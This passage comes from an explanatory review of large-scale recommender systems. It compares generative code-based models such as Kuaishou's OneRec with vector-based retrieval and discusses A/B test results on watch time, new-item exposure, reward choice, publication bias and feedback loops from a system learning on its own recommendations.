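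Kuaishou replaced both retrieval and ranking with one generative model. In a test on 1 percent of its main traffic, *OneRec* (2025) raised total watch time by 1.68 percent over the multi-stage system. In a later test in the *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), generation alone changed the time people spent in Kuaishou's two apps by only 0.01 and 0.06 percent relative to the old system. When a reward model chose among the generated videos, the time rose by 0.54 and 1.24 percent. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from scoring candidates after generating them, as a ranking stage does.

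Tencent's service, described in *TGR* (2026), converts each generated code to a vector by adding up its list entries, then finds the ten items nearest that vector. With 50 codes, this gives at most 500 candidates.

Pinterest has stayed with vectors. Li and colleagues at Pinterest cite evidence that codes are not clearly better, because they lose some information about each item through compression and can fail on new items. On home-feed data, *PinRec* found 68 percent of the target items, while TIGER, an early method based on codes, found 21 percent. However, Pinterest's engineers built *PinRec*, and the dispute over baselines showed how much such comparisons depend on tuning.

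### New and rarely watched items

Giving each person several vectors improves only how the model represents people, so a new item still needs its own vector. Sequence models have the same problem. Xu and colleagues address it by computing a title's vector from its content. During training, they hide some of the vectors learned from viewing, which forces the model to use the content. Netflix also chooses which artwork to show each member, and *Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (2026) explains that the model used to fall back on popularity when a title or image was new. Adding vectors from an image model gave it information other than popularity to use.

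*GenZ* (2025) used the Netflix Prize data to compare film vectors predicted from descriptions with vectors learned from ratings. A vector predicted from a film's description was about as accurate as one learned from 4,000 ratings. Neither was very accurate, with a cosine similarity of about 0.59 to the target vector.

Codes should help new items, because a new video's code begins like those of existing videos with similar content. Some companies use the codes as inputs to ordinary ranking models, and *IDs That Mean Something* (2026) cites deployments at Google, Kuaishou and Meta that improved results for new items. YouTube's generative model also spread its recommendations over more videos than the model with stored vectors did, with 2.6 times as many different long videos and 13 times as many Shorts making up 95 percent of the recommendations shown.

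At Kuaishou, by contrast, views of new videos fell when a new version of the generative model answered every request in a test on 1 percent of traffic (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). They fell by 45 percent in the main app and 37 percent in a lighter version, while comments rose by 29 and 17 percent. The main test hadn't shown this drop, partly because the new model answered only some of the treatment group's requests and partly because the test's published results don't include views of new videos. The codes didn't prevent the drop, perhaps because the model learns from rewards for behaviour that established videos produce more reliably.

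*Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) describes a later system at Kwai, Kuaishou's Brazilian app, with separate output networks for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with its own quota of candidates. In a seven-day test, the measure for new videos rose by 2.09 percent and time in the app by 0.37 percent. The rise for new videos is small compared with the 45 percent fall in the other test, although the two tests used different apps and baselines.

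In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026) analysed a 60-day Netflix experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers in early 2025. The control group kept the old recommender, while the treatment group received every improvement that Netflix released during the period. Total viewing increased in the treatment group. Both recommendations and viewing shifted from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones, with little change for the most obscure.

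Aridor and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which a recommender falls back on hits when it can't tell whether a person would like something less popular. Better methods can tell with less data, which helps moderately popular titles most. Hits already reach the people who want them, and obscure titles still have too little data and are the best choice for too few people. This fits the earlier calculation that 20 ratings alone are too few to locate a film. However, the experiment tested several changes at once, so it doesn't show how much of the shift came from better embeddings.

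### Engagement and preference

Live tests have an advantage over recorded data because they assign users at random. The two groups differ only by chance and by the version they receive, so a large enough difference in behaviour must come from the change. Large services can detect very small effects. Five percent of Kuaishou's 400 million daily users is 20 million people. If the standard deviation of watch time across users equals its mean, chance alone typically makes two groups of that size differ by about 0.03 percent. The *OneRec Technical Report* accordingly counts a 0.1 percent change in app time as significant. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, the 0.54 percent gain from adding the reward model is about 19 seconds a day.

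The tests measure behaviour, and a change that raises one measure can leave others flat or lower them. In a five-day test on Kwai, *CREAD* (2024) raised watch time by 0.29 percent, while likes, follows, shares and comments didn't change significantly. On YouTube, generated recommendations of long videos got 42 percent more clicks per showing than the older model's, but people watched each video for 28 percent less time. They also watched a larger fraction of each video, so the videos were probably shorter. Whether these recommendations suited people better depends on which measure is used to judge them.

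The choice of reward also changes what a model learns to recommend. Kuaishou trained one version of OneRec-V2 on a reward model that combines several goals and another on feedback based mainly on watch time. In the main app, comments rose by 15.5 percent with the reward model and by 0.9 percent with the watch-time feedback, while app time rose slightly more with the latter. Kuaishou did not ask users in either experiment whether they were glad to have watched.

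Most of the tests above also lasted only five days to two weeks, too short to show whether people tire of a narrower feed or cancel a subscription. Netflix's experiment ran for 60 days, and Tencent kept a small group on the old system after its two-week test to keep measuring the difference.

Companies also decide which tests to publish. Nearly every paper here reports a gain on its main measure, and engineers have little reason to write up a new embedding that made no difference. The published gains are therefore probably larger than a typical change produces, which makes Kuaishou's reported fall in views of new videos unusually informative. Some papers, including Snap's, also leave out the absolute numbers.

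### Learning from the system's own recommendations

The items a recommender shows determine which reactions it can learn from next. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* tested this effect by comparing two versions of the model trained on about the same number of examples of people's reactions to videos. One version's examples all came from the older multi-stage system, while the other's included reactions to the generative model's own recommendations. Both treated videos with high watch time for their length as successes and explicit dislikes as failures. The table shows the changes in the main app compared with the first version of OneRec.

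| Measure | Without its own recommendations | With its own recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.17% | +0.23% |
| Watch time | +1.05% | +0.65% |
| Videos viewed | −0.90% | +0.72% |
| Likes | −0.19% | +2.90% |
| Comments | −4.98% | +6.39% |

Almost every measure improved when the model learned from its own recommendations, although watch time gained less. Learning this way probably helps because a model tends to recommend the videos it overrates. The older system may never have shown those videos to the same people, so its records can't correct the mistake, but data from the model's own recommendations includes how people react to them.

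The same process can work against items the model leaves out. If new videos get 45 percent fewer views, each takes about 1.8 times as long to collect a given number of reactions. Its vector or predicted score stays unreliable for longer, which makes the model less likely to recommend it. Ohsaka and Togashi's simulation followed this kind of cycle over several rounds of training, but Kuaishou's test measured only the first step, the drop in views.

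An ordinary live test can't easily measure a new model's long-term harm, because the test and control groups share a catalogue and often training data. When 1 percent of users get the new model, it can still learn from the other 99 percent's reactions to new videos. Once everyone has the new model, no one is left to supply those reactions, so a small test may understate the harm. Keeping a holdback group for longer doesn't solve this if both models keep learning from everyone's behaviour. To observe the full cycle, a company would have to train a separate model for each group on that group's data alone and run them in parallel for months.
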